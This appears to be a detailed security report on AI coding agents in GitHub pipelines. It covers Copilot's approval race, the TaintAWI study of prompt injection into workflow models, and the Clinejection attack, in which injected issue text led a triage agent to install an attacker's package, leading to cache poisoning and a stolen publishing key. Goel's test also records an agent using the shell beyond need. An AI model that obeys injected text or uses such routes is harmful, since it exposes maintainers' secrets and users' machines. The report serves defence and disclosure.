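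GitHub fixed the trigger within two days of the report by stopping pull requests against Copilot's branches from starting `pull_request_target` workflows (Khan gives both 22 and 23 May as the date). It fixed the race in July and paid Khan a bounty for the high-severity report at the end of that month. GitHub's December 2025 change to `pull_request_target` closed the same route for workflows that other bots might leave on side branches.

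A second vulnerability may still be open. On 22 May Khan reported another way to exploit the same general behaviour, and he has withheld the details until GitHub fixes it. He asked about progress in October and confirmed on 2 December that the vulnerability was still present. His article still described it as unfixed in July 2026, and no fix appears to have been publicly announced since. Khan also writes that Copilot users face no risk from attackers who change issues and run workflows without approval. This is hard to reconcile with an open second vulnerability unless that one works differently, which outsiders can't tell without the details.

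### The same race in other bots

François Proulx of the security company BoostSecurity found the Copilot flaw independently and reported it on 3 June 2025. GitHub marked the report as a duplicate the next day and confirmed in November that it had fixed the flaw. In *Split-Second Side Doors* (2025), Proulx explains that the search began with a bot at the chipmaker NVIDIA that worked without a language model.

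The NVIDIA bot helped maintainers test outside contributions. When a maintainer approved a pull request in a comment, the bot copied the contributor's code from the fork to a branch inside the repository, where the code could run with more permissions. The contributor could replace the code after the approval but before the bot copied it. The bot also had permission to write workflow files, so the replacement could include a new workflow with access to all the repository's secrets. Proulx reported this on 2 April 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed a fix on 1 May. Maintainers now have to give the hash of the commit they are approving, so the bot can't copy a later one.

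The maintainers of Jupyter Notebook, a popular programming tool, knew about the race and had added a check that compared the time of the contributor's last push with the time of the maintainer's comment. But the script read the push time from the wrong place and got nothing, and the workflow then skipped the check instead of stopping. An attacker who won the race could have run code with a job token that had write access to the repository. Proulx says that the researcher who reported the original flaw had reviewed this fix. The project disabled the workflow in November 2025.

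In the NVIDIA and Copilot cases, a bot with an insider's permissions let a stranger's material bypass the restrictions on forks. Copilot's case is harder to inspect because Copilot turned text into code, while the NVIDIA bot copied existing code, so Copilot's maintainer approves a request before any code exists. An issue also has no commit hash to approve. The nearest equivalent is to give the agent the issue's text as it stood when the maintainer assigned it, or to refuse the task if someone has edited the text since. Neither researcher explains which method GitHub chose.

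### How the approval gate has changed

GitHub's restrictions on Copilot now involve two approvals. One allows workflows to run on Copilot's branch, and the other counts towards the repository's requirements for merging. During 2026 GitHub made human involvement in both optional.

In mid-2025, GitHub's instructions for reviewing Copilot's work mentioned no way to turn off the first approval. GitHub compares this approval to the one for outside contributors, which is misleading because an ordinary run from a fork stays restricted after a maintainer approves it, whereas an approved run on Copilot's branch may get both write access and secrets. The approval button has the same label in both cases, but a careless click on Copilot's branch can do far more damage.

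On 13 March 2026, GitHub gave repository administrators a setting that lets Copilot's workflows run without waiting for approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for a person delays the test results that show whether Copilot's work is good. This delay matters because an agent can't correct its mistakes quickly if it has to wait for approval. Approval remains the default, and GitHub warns administrators that skipping it may give unreviewed code from Copilot write access to the repository or access to its secrets.

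Khan had predicted something close to this. He expected developers to tire of approving Copilot's runs and to automate the approvals, perhaps with a cursory check by a language model, so that people would review only the initial prompt. Administrators no longer need to build that automation. Khan also complained that GitHub didn't offer the same approval step for runs started by other companies' agents. It still doesn't for agents that use an app token or a personal access token.

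The second approval is for merging. Many repositories require at least one person other than the author to approve a change. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the person who asked Copilot for a change can't supply that approval, so someone else has to. Otherwise, a developer could get around the rule by having Copilot write the code.

Since 1 September 2026, that second reviewer can be Copilot. Administrators can let an approval from Copilot's code review count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to particular file paths, and a new commit cancels the approval. GitHub's *Application card* still advises people to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, never to replace them.

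The file-path limit is useful, but owners have to choose the paths well. If they only stop Copilot from approving changes to workflow files, it can still approve changes to the scripts and settings that those workflows load.

GitHub says that Copilot reads the files that tell it what to look for in a review, such as `AGENTS.md`, from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to them before merging. An author can therefore change Copilot's instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. When Copilot could only comment, the worst result was a bad comment. If its approval counts, the author has some control over one of the repository's approval gates. GitHub's guide doesn't mention an exception for reviews that can approve.

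GitHub doesn't describe what happens if an administrator turns on both options, so the following is an inference. Suppose the repository requires one approval. Someone with write access asks Copilot for a change. Copilot pushes it, and the workflows start at once with whatever credentials they normally have. Copilot's code review then approves the pull request, and somebody merges it.

A person still requests the work, and normally a person merges it. But neither step requires anyone to read the code, and the same person can do both. The merge also comes after the first runs, so it can't protect the secrets those runs used. A person may not even have to approve each merge, because the *Application card* mentions an "agent merge" option in GitHub's desktop app, which a user has to enable.

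It is unclear from GitHub's guide whether an approval from Copilot's code review counts on a pull request that the Copilot agent wrote. If it doesn't count, a second person still has to approve the merge, though the earlier runs would go ahead regardless. Owners can also keep a person involved by requiring a reviewer's approval before a workflow can use particular secrets.

GitHub has made a similar change to how Copilot works on developers' own machines. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available, a mode in which a language model approves requests it classes as clearly safe and refers the rest to the user. In November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced that administrators could manage Copilot's review settings through an API. An automated run with an administrator's credentials can presumably now change those settings too.

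### Letting an agent start the pipeline

Copilot triggers pipeline runs by pushing code, and by default those runs wait for approval. Goel tested a less restricted setup, in which the agent had a tool for running a pipeline at any time. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could also read and write files, run shell commands and send web requests.

Goel ran each of the experiment's four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with a defence chosen for that scenario, making 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data out.

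| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without defence | Unsafe runs with defence | Tasks completed, without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when file access is enough | A list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 |
| Files in the repository contain injected instructions | A content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| The agent can reach secrets in its environment | Cleaning the environment | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
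| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy checks | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |

In the pipeline scenario, secrets leaked in every run without policy checks and in none with them. The agent completed its task each time, so an owner who looked only at whether the work got done would have missed the leaks. Goel found that runs with the checks took less time, because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls.

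These results look decisive, but ten runs can't establish a rate very precisely. A *Wilson interval* gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed proportion. If an event happens in all n runs, the lower end of the interval is

n / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With ten runs, this is 10 / (10 + 3.84), or about 72%. By the same reasoning, if the event never happens, the upper end is 3.84 / (10 + 3.84), or about 28%.

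The leak rate in this set-up could have been as low as 72% without the checks and as high as 28% with them, so the checks almost certainly helped. But ten runs without a leak can't rule out that the checks would let secrets out in one run out of four, which would make them useless to a real project.

The result for injected instructions is even weaker. The intervals are roughly 60% to 98% without the content filter and 24% to 76% with it, and because they overlap, the experiment doesn't establish that the filter helped. Goel thinks filtering did less well here because injected instructions are hard to distinguish from material the agent needs for its task. The filter also added 3,219 seconds to the recorded time because the agent kept retrying when it couldn't read something.

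The intervals account only for chance variation between runs of the same test, so more runs would narrow them without showing what happens in a different pipeline. Goel used one model and four artificial scenarios, and says the aim was to illustrate the risks, not to estimate how common they are. The 100% leak rate may also reflect the scenario more than GPT-5.1, since the danger was in a script that the pipeline ran. A real project with harmless scripts would start from a much lower rate, and an attacker would first have to get a harmful script into it.

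The first scenario, by contrast, needed no attacker. In four of ten runs, the agent used the shell when simpler tools would have been enough, although it had permission to do so. There is little public evidence of agents reaching beyond their permissions through a pipeline without an attacker involved.

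## When later pipeline steps act on an agent's output

An agent can influence a privileged run just by returning text that the workflow acts on, even if it edits no files and runs no commands. Suppose a workflow sends each new issue to a language model, which returns the name of the team that should handle it. An ordinary script then assigns the issue to that team, using a job token with write access. The model has no token or tools, but its output determines what the script does. If a stranger wrote the issue, they have some influence over that output.

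The danger depends on how the script uses the agent's answer. If the script checks the answer against a list of five teams, the worst result is that the wrong team gets the issue. If it pastes the answer into a command, the stranger may be able to run code with the job's permissions.

The main public evidence on how often workflows do this is a May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. They call the general problem *agentic workflow injection*, in which text from an issue, pull request or comment reaches a model inside a workflow and influences what the workflow does. They assume an attacker who can open issues, comment and propose changes, but can't edit the project's workflow files or settings and hasn't stolen anyone's account.

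In *prompt-to-agent* cases, the stranger's text reaches an agent that may misuse its own tools. In *prompt-to-script* cases, a later script acts on what the model wrote. A workflow can have both problems.

### The Codex issue labeller

Wang and colleagues' main example comes from openai/codex, the public repository for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When someone opens an issue there, a job puts the issue's title and body into a prompt that Codex uses to choose suitable labels. Codex's final message becomes the job's output. Another job reads the labels from that output and adds them to the issue.

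In an April 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, one job runs Codex and another applies the labels. The Codex job's token can only read the code, while the labelling job's token can write to issues, so only the labelling job can change anything on GitHub. But Codex picks the labels, which gives it some influence over a job whose token it never holds. That makes the workflow a prompt-to-script case. It is also a prompt-to-agent case, because Codex is an agent that reads a stranger's text alongside OpenAI's instructions.

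According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, only people with write access to a repository can trigger the action by default. The labeller overrides this so that anyone can trigger it, which is more or less necessary because most people who report bugs in a public project don't have write access. Restoring the default would close the hole, but the labeller would then skip most of the issues it is meant to label.

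An attacker wouldn't gain much from this version of the workflow. Codex has to return a list of strings, and the script can only use each string as a label, although nothing checks them against the project's real labels. GitHub supplies the issue number, so the labels go on the attacker's own issue. Because the script uses the job token, a new label doesn't start other workflows. A wrong label could still mislead a maintainer or cause a scheduled job to sort the issue incorrectly. The job that runs Codex also holds a paid OpenAI key, which the action tries to protect by removing administrator rights on the runner before Codex starts.

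A stranger can affect more than their own issue when the agent's output also determines which issue a later step changes. Google's official example for its Gemini CLI action labelled issues in batches, and Gemini returned both the labels and the issue number for each set. A script checked the labels, but not whether Gemini had been given an issue with that number. A stranger could therefore use a malicious issue to change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw. They counted more than 100 workflows that had adopted the example or a close variant.

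The most serious worked example was a template that GitHub offered for new workflows. It asked a model to summarise each new issue, then posted the summary as a comment. The script inserted the summary directly into a command without safeguards. A stranger who could steer the summary could therefore run code on the runner, with access to a job token that could write to issues and read the repository.

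GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by making the script handle the summary only as data. The fix didn't change existing copies, and 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues later flagged still used the old version.

Developers would reasonably copy these examples because of the companies that published them. GitHub also published a sample workflow that used a model to check whether each new issue or pull request was spam, in a job with write access to issues and pull requests.

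### How taint analysis works

To look for such workflows in bulk, Wang and colleagues built a tool called TaintAWI, which uses *taint analysis*, a way of following untrusted data through a program. Compiler researchers have studied this method since the 1970s, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

The analyst first lists the places where untrusted data enters, called *sources*, and the operations where it could do harm, called *sinks*. Data from a source is tainted, and so is anything computed from it. If tainted data reaches a sink, the tool reports a possible vulnerability, unless a step along the way, called a *sanitiser*, makes the data safe. On a website, for example, the source might be a form where visitors type their names, the sink a database query, and the sanitiser a function that stops the database from treating a name as part of the query.

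TaintAWI's sources are text an outsider can write, such as issue titles, comments, branch names and commit messages. Its sinks are the prompts of agents with tools, and any later operation that can change something, such as a scripted edit to an issue or a push to the repository. Its sanitisers are mostly checks on who caused the run, such as a list of permitted users. They don't include a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions, because the model reads that line the same way it reads the attack, so the line can't enforce anything.

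The program reads workflow files without running them. It turns each workflow into a graph whose nodes are values and steps and whose arrows show where data can go. It then applies five rules. In these rules, τ(v) = ⊤ means that node v is tainted, u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v, and Src is the set of sources. For an action A that calls a model, Prompt(A) is the set of inputs that become part of the prompt, and Output(A) is the set of outputs the model writes.

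1. **u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤.** Anything an outsider can write starts out tainted.
2. **τ(u) = ⊤ and u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤.** Taint travels with the data, through variables, files and the outputs that one job passes to another.
3. **τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and A is agentic → prompt-to-agent.** If tainted text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, TaintAWI records a prompt-to-agent path.
4. **τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A) and v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤.** If the prompt is tainted, everything the model writes in response is tainted.
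5. **τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w and w is a script sink → prompt-to-script.** If tainted model output reaches an operation that can change something, TaintAWI records a prompt-to-script path.

In the Codex labeller, rule 1 taints the issue's title and body, and rule 2 carries the taint into the prompt. Because Codex is an agent, rule 3 records a prompt-to-agent path. Rule 4 then taints Codex's final message, and rule 2 carries that taint into the labelling job. When the script edits the issue, rule 5 records a prompt-to-script path.

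A path is a vulnerability only if a stranger can start the run. TaintAWI therefore checks the trigger, the workflow's conditions and the action's settings, and discards paths that an effective guard blocks. It keeps the labeller's path because the labeller's setting allows any user.

### Why the model's output inherits the taint

Rule 4 is unusual because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt affected a language model's answer. In ordinary software, an analyst can read the code and see which inputs contribute to a result. A language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, and the answer can depend entirely on an issue included in the prompt without repeating a word of it. The cautious assumption is therefore that every part of the prompt affected the answer.

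Other researchers make the same assumption. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built a system that labels data, for instance by whether it came from an untrusted source, and gives each model response the combined labels of everything the model read. The drawback is that the labels spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

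*Sightline* (2026) gives a simple case where the assumption is too cautious. A prompt contains two inserted pieces of text, and the analysis marks the model's short answer as tainted by both, even though the answer depends on only one. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tries to be more precise by predicting whether the content of each inserted piece can get through the model to a dangerous operation. Better predictions would mean fewer false alarms. But a security tool that relies on them will miss an attack if it wrongly predicts that the content can't reach such an operation, and attackers can look for those cases.

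For workflows, the bigger limitation of rule 4 may be that it ignores how much control the attacker gets. It treats the output of a model that can only answer "spam" or "not spam" as just as tainted as a free-form paragraph, although the paragraph gives an attacker far more control. Like E(a), a TaintAWI report therefore gives only an upper bound on what a stranger could achieve.

### How many workflows are exposed

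Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions that workflows use to call models, drawn from GitHub's AI category and their own searches. Of these, 453 let a workflow's author supply a prompt, and 371 returned model-written output that later steps could use. Only 21 let the workflow's author restrict who could trigger the action.

That 2% makes the gap look somewhat worse than it is, because 301 of the 1,033 actions turned out not to use a language model at all. The 21 also include Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex action, which together appear in more workflows than the other eight of the ten most-used actions combined. (A language model extracted these properties from each action's files, and agreed with the researchers on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions.)

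TaintAWI analyzed 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories in about 12 minutes and found tainted paths in 881 of them. Of those 881, 362 (41.1%) had an effective guard. In 306 of the guarded workflows, the only effective guard came from the action. Another 27 relied only on a check in the workflow itself, and 29 had both. So only 56 of the 881 workflows had an effective check written by the workflow's own author, and most of the protection came from the developers of a few actions.

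TaintAWI reported the other 519 workflows. Wang and colleagues reviewed all of them by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows they had scanned. They classed 419 as prompt-to-script and 103 as prompt-to-agent, including 26 that were both. In 429 of the 496, the untrusted text could come from an issue's title or body.

### One action behind most of the cases

GitHub's ai-inference action accounts for 393 of the 496 cases, or 79%. The table shows the number of exploitable cases for five actions and the number of workflows that use each one. The percentages are calculated from Wang and colleagues' counts.

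| Action | Can restrict callers | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference (GitHub) | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli (Google) | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action (Anthropic) | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| codex-action (OpenAI) | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action (Anthropic) | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The actions that can restrict callers have much lower rates, which fits the guard figures. The restriction may not be the whole cause, since people may use these actions for different jobs. An action that people mostly use to summarise strangers' issues will have more exposed workflows than one they mostly use on their own code.

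ai-inference also explains why prompt-to-script cases are so common in the results. Wang and colleagues class it as a plain model call, which takes a prompt and returns text. It isn't an agent in their sense, so rule 3 can't apply to it and all its cases must be prompt-to-script only. Subtracting the 103 prompt-to-agent cases from 496 leaves 393 that are prompt-to-script only, exactly the number for ai-inference. Among workflows that use an actual agent, then, 26 of 103 had the prompt-to-script problem, or about a quarter. The headline figure is 84%.

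Most of the ai-inference cases have probably stopped working since the study. By default, the action sends prompts to GitHub Models, which workflows could call with a credential they already had. GitHub (2026) shut the service down for all customers on 30 July. A workflow that still uses the default can't get an answer from the model, and a failed step normally stops the steps after it.

The flaw remains in the workflow file, though. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) learned of the shutdown when one of his own workflows failed, and he fixed it by switching to an OpenAI key. Anyone who fixes a vulnerable workflow this way makes it exploitable again and adds another secret that could be stolen. There appears to be no public count of maintainers who have done this.

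*GH-AWTrace* (2026) collected 25,014 workflows written for GitHub Agentic Workflows, nearly twice as many as Wang and colleagues scanned. In this newer system, workflow authors use a single file to declare the agent's task, its permissions and the outputs it may produce. Requiring them to declare outputs could lead to fewer prompt-to-script flaws, or different ones, so the 3.7% shouldn't be applied to this system.

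### What existing scanners missed

Wang and colleagues also ran four existing tools on the same workflows. PIScanner and a set of rules from the security company Aikido already checked for prompt injection. Aikido had earlier documented attacks on AI workflows under the name PromptPwnd. Argus and CodeQL were general taint analysers, and Wang and colleagues configured them to recognise which action inputs were agent prompts.

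Of the four tools compared with TaintAWI, PIScanner covered the most cases, 78 of 496, and Argus the fewest, 66. None of the four found any prompt-to-script cases. Each raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts, far more than TaintAWI, although Wang and colleagues didn't determine how many of those alerts were correct.

This comparison favours TaintAWI heavily. The 496 cases all came from TaintAWI's own reports, so TaintAWI was bound to cover every one of them. The other tools stop at the prompt and had no chance of finding the 393 cases that were prompt-to-script only. On the 103 prompt-to-agent cases, which they could in principle find, they covered between 64% and 76%. The fairer conclusion is that existing tools did reasonably well on the problem they could detect and that nobody had built one for the other. (GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* has since listed a new check for untrusted text reaching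 a model's system prompt, but it applies to JavaScript and TypeScript code.)

An *ablation study*, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes, shows how much TaintAWI depends on rule 4. Without that rule, it found only the 103 prompt-to-agent cases. When Wang and colleagues stopped it from following data between steps, jobs and reusable workflows, it found 89. Without the analysis of scripts inside workflow files, it found 442. Removing the guard check lost no cases but raised the number of reports from 519 to 881.

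The number of vulnerable workflows that TaintAWI missed is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 reports from each of the four other tools, using only reports that TaintAWI hadn't also made, and found 13 real vulnerabilities among the 400. That is only 3.25%, but the tools made thousands of such reports. PIScanner alone made about 2,000, and if the same rate held there, they would contain about 65 missed cases, a large addition to the 103 prompt-to-agent cases. The sample provides almost no evidence about missed prompt-to-script cases, because it includes only workflows that another tool flagged, and none of those tools follows a model's output into a script.

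### How much harm the cases could do

"Exploitable" here means that Wang and colleagues read the workflow and concluded that a stranger could influence it. They had a clear threat model and rejected 23 of the reports, but they were checking the results of their own tool. They also acknowledge that some paths may be hard to exploit in practice, for example because a secret is unavailable or the workflow fails when it runs. Isbarov and colleagues, who tested attacks in live pipelines, note that success can depend on details such as the sandbox and the network rules. An attacker must also get the model to do what they want, and reading the workflow file can't show how often that would work.

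Maintainers' responses provide some outside confirmation. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496 cases, and these were still unfixed. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the 343 new cases, in repositories with at least one GitHub star (a user's bookmark, often used as a rough measure of popularity) or a record of a successful run. The other 156 were in repositories with neither, many of which may be abandoned experiments.

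For 102 of the 187, the maintainers offered no private way to report a vulnerability, so Wang and colleagues asked them to set one up, without disclosing the details publicly. They formally reported the remaining 85 and received 26 replies. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of these cases, and OpenAI and Google are listed as having acknowledged the other two. Two of the fixed cases have entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The replies suggest that the reports maintainers checked were usually right, although maintainers who thought a report was wrong may not have answered.

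The 26 cases are in 23 repositories with about 134,000 stars in total. More than half of those stars belong to openai/codex, where the reachable effect seems to be a wrong label. Eleven of the 23 repositories have fewer than 20 stars each. Wang and colleagues cite the 421,098 stars across all 440 affected repositories as a sign that the problem affects active projects. It certainly affects some, but openai/codex alone accounts for 18% of those stars.

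The figures on impact are also hard to interpret. In 391 of the 496 cases (79%), the stranger could influence a write to GitHub, which could be anything from adding a label or comment to making a more serious change to the repository. Shell or tool execution covers 307 cases, and may include scripts that only process the model's text as well as ones that would run a stranger's command. Only 81 cases involved writing files, and 4 involved sending data over the network. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the runs could push code or held a publishing key, which would be a better measure of the danger than the total.

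A workflow whose token has few permissions can still cause serious harm. If a stranger can run commands on the runner, as the old GitHub template allowed, those commands may leave files for a more privileged run to use, which is how Clinejection reached a release workflow. Restricting the stranger to choosing between existing labels prevents this.

Wang and colleagues advise workflow authors to check a model's output against a fixed list or format before a script uses it. They also suggest putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text itself. This separates the stranger's text from the maintainer's instructions, but the model still reads that text, and they didn't test whether the change makes attacks less likely to succeed. TaintAWI would probably no longer report the workflow, because the file would no longer show untrusted text flowing into the prompt.

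## When pipeline runs share stored files

A workflow that sorts issues and a workflow that publishes releases may share only a place to store files. If the sorting run leaves an altered file there, the release run may later load and execute it with access to the publishing keys, even though the sorting run never holds those keys or starts the release. In early 2026, this arrangement exposed the publishing keys of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, to anyone with a GitHub account.

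### Caches and artifacts

A *cache* saves a pipeline from downloading the same components for every run. A run stores the components under a key, which workflow authors usually compute from the file that lists the components and their exact versions. When a later run computes the same key, GitHub restores the stored copy. The key depends on the list rather than the stored files, so a matching key doesn't prove that the files are the ones listed.

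An *artifact* is a file that a run saves as its result, such as a built program or a test report. It belongs to the run that produced it, and a later workflow has to request it. When a privileged workflow follows a restricted one through `workflow_run`, it must not execute the restricted workflow's artifacts, but its author can at least see which run they came from. With a cache, a run looks up a key and restores whatever is stored under it.

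GitHub says branches are the main security boundary for caches. According to its *Dependency caching* documentation, a run looks for a matching entry in its own branch's cache first and then in the default branch's. An agent on a side branch therefore can't plant files for a release that runs on the default branch, but every branch can load anything a run saves to the default branch's cache.

The cache boundary separates branches but not levels of privilege. Workflows triggered by `issues` and by `schedule` share a cache because both run on the default branch, even though any stranger can start the first kind and the second runs only at set times. Until June 2026, both could write to the cache.

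An owner could easily miss this because cache access doesn't depend on the job token's permissions. GitHub gives each run a separate credential for the cache, and Khan points out in *Clinejection* that a run can use it even if its workflow never mentions caching. An owner could therefore make the job token read-only and still leave the cache open to changes.

GitHub does not let a run overwrite an existing entry, and deleting one requires a job token with extra permissions. But GitHub evicts the least recently used entries when a repository exceeds its storage limit, so an attacker could remove a legitimate entry without permission to delete it. Khan writes that this attack became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub switched from evicting entries once a day to evicting them immediately.

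Saving a file to a cache isn't an event, so it starts no run and reaches no approval gate. The release starts at its usual time for its usual reason. In the notation used for effective authority, let W(r) be the stored files that run r can write, and R(s) the stored files that run s loads. Then r may be able to influence s if

W(r) ∩ R(s) ≠ ∅

that is, if the two sets overlap. The overlap is only a warning, since s might treat the file as harmless data. But it gives an owner two ways to break the connection: stop r from writing the file, or stop s from loading it.

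### Cline's triage agent

Cline's maintainers added a workflow on 21 December 2025 that used Anthropic's Claude Code Action to answer and sort new issues. They let anyone trigger the action, as OpenAI did with its issue labeller, and gave the agent tools for running shell commands and editing files. The workflow copied each issue's title into the agent's prompt.

Cline had restricted the job token. According to its *Postmortem* (2026), the token could only read the repository and write to issues. The only other credential the agent could reach directly was a paid Anthropic key. Someone who reviewed just the workflow file would probably have expected nothing worse than unwanted comments and a large bill.

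The workflow ran on the default branch, however, and so did Cline's nightly release workflows, which published test versions of its software. The nightly workflows loaded components from the shared cache in runs that held publishing keys. Cline's production release workflow didn't use the cache, but this didn't help much, because the nightly keys could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, issue keys per publisher rather than per extension, and both versions had the same publisher. An npm key can be limited to one package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool as the same package.

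| Action | Direct authority, P(a) | Effective authority, E(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Yes | Yes |
| Write to issues (job token) | Yes | Yes |
| Run commands on the triage runner | Yes | Yes |
| Use the Anthropic key | Yes | Yes |
| Save files to the default branch's cache | Yes, though the job token's permissions don't show it | Yes |
| Run code in the nightly release jobs | No | Yes, through the cache |
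| Publish the editor extension (marketplace keys) | No | Up to what the keys allow, including production releases |
| Publish the command-line tool (npm key) | No | Up to what the key allows, including production releases |

When Cline first replied to Khan in February, it wrote that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. But the approval protected only the production workflow. Someone who had copied a nightly key could publish the packages from their own computer without running any of Cline's workflows.

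### What Khan demonstrated

Khan, who also found the Copilot flaw, noticed the problem in late December. He tested it on a copy of Cline's repository that he controlled, using his own Anthropic key and a workflow changed only to produce more detailed logs. Text in an issue's title got the agent to install a package he chose, and installing it ran his code on the runner. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, complied in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made.

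This demonstrated only the first step. Khan inferred the rest from Cline's workflow files and from how GitHub's cache behaved, without poisoning Cline's cache or taking its keys. His reasoning is still strong, because he had already published Cacheract, a tool that demonstrates cache poisoning, and had used the same technique in several other disclosures. Cline also accepted his account of how the attack could work in its post-mortem.

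Getting Cline to respond was harder. On 1 January 2026 Khan sent a report through GitHub's private reporting system and emailed the company's security address. On 8 January he wrote to one of its developers, after another researcher had asked about the report in Cline's chat forum. He messaged the chief executive on 18 January, then emailed the company again on 7 February and received a ticket number. On 9 February, after 39 days without a substantive reply, he published his findings. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and later called its response time unacceptable.

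### What an unknown actor did

Someone else may have found the flaw before it was public. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release workflows failed at a clean-up step that rarely fails, and the step produced no output. Khan recognised this as a trace that his own tool, Cacheract, leaves when its changes don't work properly on the runner. He also saw signs that a cache entry lacked the components it should have held. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, perhaps with Cacheract.

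The failures are good evidence that altered files reached the nightly runs. They are weaker evidence that a key was taken from those runs, because they came from a malfunction, and a successful attempt to take a key might not have made any step fail.

On 10 February, the day after the disclosure, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX keys for Cline. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every publishing key, and that it had checked all releases since 21 December and found no unauthorized ones. That check could have detected a stolen key only if someone had already used it to publish a release.

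Cline had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. To confirm the deletion, its staff had checked npm's page listing an organisation's tokens. The page showed none, but it doesn't display tokens of the exposed kind. A better test would have been to try the exposed token and check that npm refused it.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It matched the previous release except for one added install script, which npm runs when it installs the package. The script installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's machine and has wide access to it.

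Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that StepSecurity, a company that monitors packages, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier releases had come from Cline's pipeline through trusted publishing, with a signed record of where each was built, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. It still stayed up for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version, warned users against 2.3.0 and revoked the correct token. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of affected people is probably smaller, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download the same package several times.

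Cline calls the added software, OpenClaw, benign and says its editor extensions were never affected. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without asking, since it can run commands, read stored credentials and keep running after the user removes Cline. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Nobody has reported that the intruder used OpenClaw to control any of these machines, and according to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence of exposed user data. But whoever held the token could have put anything in the package. Khan's warning about "millions of developers" concerned the editor extension, for which the anonymous emailer also claimed to have a key.

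### How the token was stolen

Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) joins these facts into one story, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw that Khan disclosed. In this account, the actor opened an issue, the agent followed its instructions, the cache carried the actor's code to a nightly run, and the same actor published the package two weeks later. Wang and colleagues' summary also has the attacker publishing through the release workflow, which conflicts with StepSecurity's finding that a user account published the package directly.

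The story is probably right, but much of it is inference. Khan calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says he can't tell whether the intruder used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done with the workflow, but that part of the account doesn't identify an issue used to do it.

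The evidence has several gaps. The failed nightly runs suggest that the cache was poisoned, but they don't show which run poisoned it. At the time, any run on the default branch could have done so. Cline removed bots that handled pull requests along with the one that handled issues, so there may have been more than one way in. There is also no public proof that the same person caused the January failures, emailed Khan and published the package. The email fits that explanation well, since its author claimed to hold a working npm key a week before someone used one.

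The incident clearly shows that a low-privilege agent's run shared a cache with runs that held production keys, and that someone obtained one of those keys. It is strong but circumstantial evidence that prompt injection caused a real unauthorised release. The logs of the triage runs might settle the question, because they could show an agent installing something it had no reason to install. Cline said in February that it was still reviewing past workflow activity.

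### What Cline and GitHub changed

Cline removed the agent and stopped loading cached files in its publishing workflows. The second change is more durable because a release job that doesn't load the cache is safe from poisoned entries whichever run wrote them, while removing the agent closed only one way of writing to the cache. Skipping the cache makes the build somewhat slower.

OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the public advisory for the release, adds that Cline moved its npm publishing to trusted publishing, which is puzzling because StepSecurity found that earlier releases already used it. Perhaps Cline used trusted publishing for ordinary releases and a stored token for nightly ones, which would fit Khan's description of the nightly workflow. Trusted publishing did not stop the February release because npm still accepted an old token for the same package, so the owner also has to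 revoke the token.

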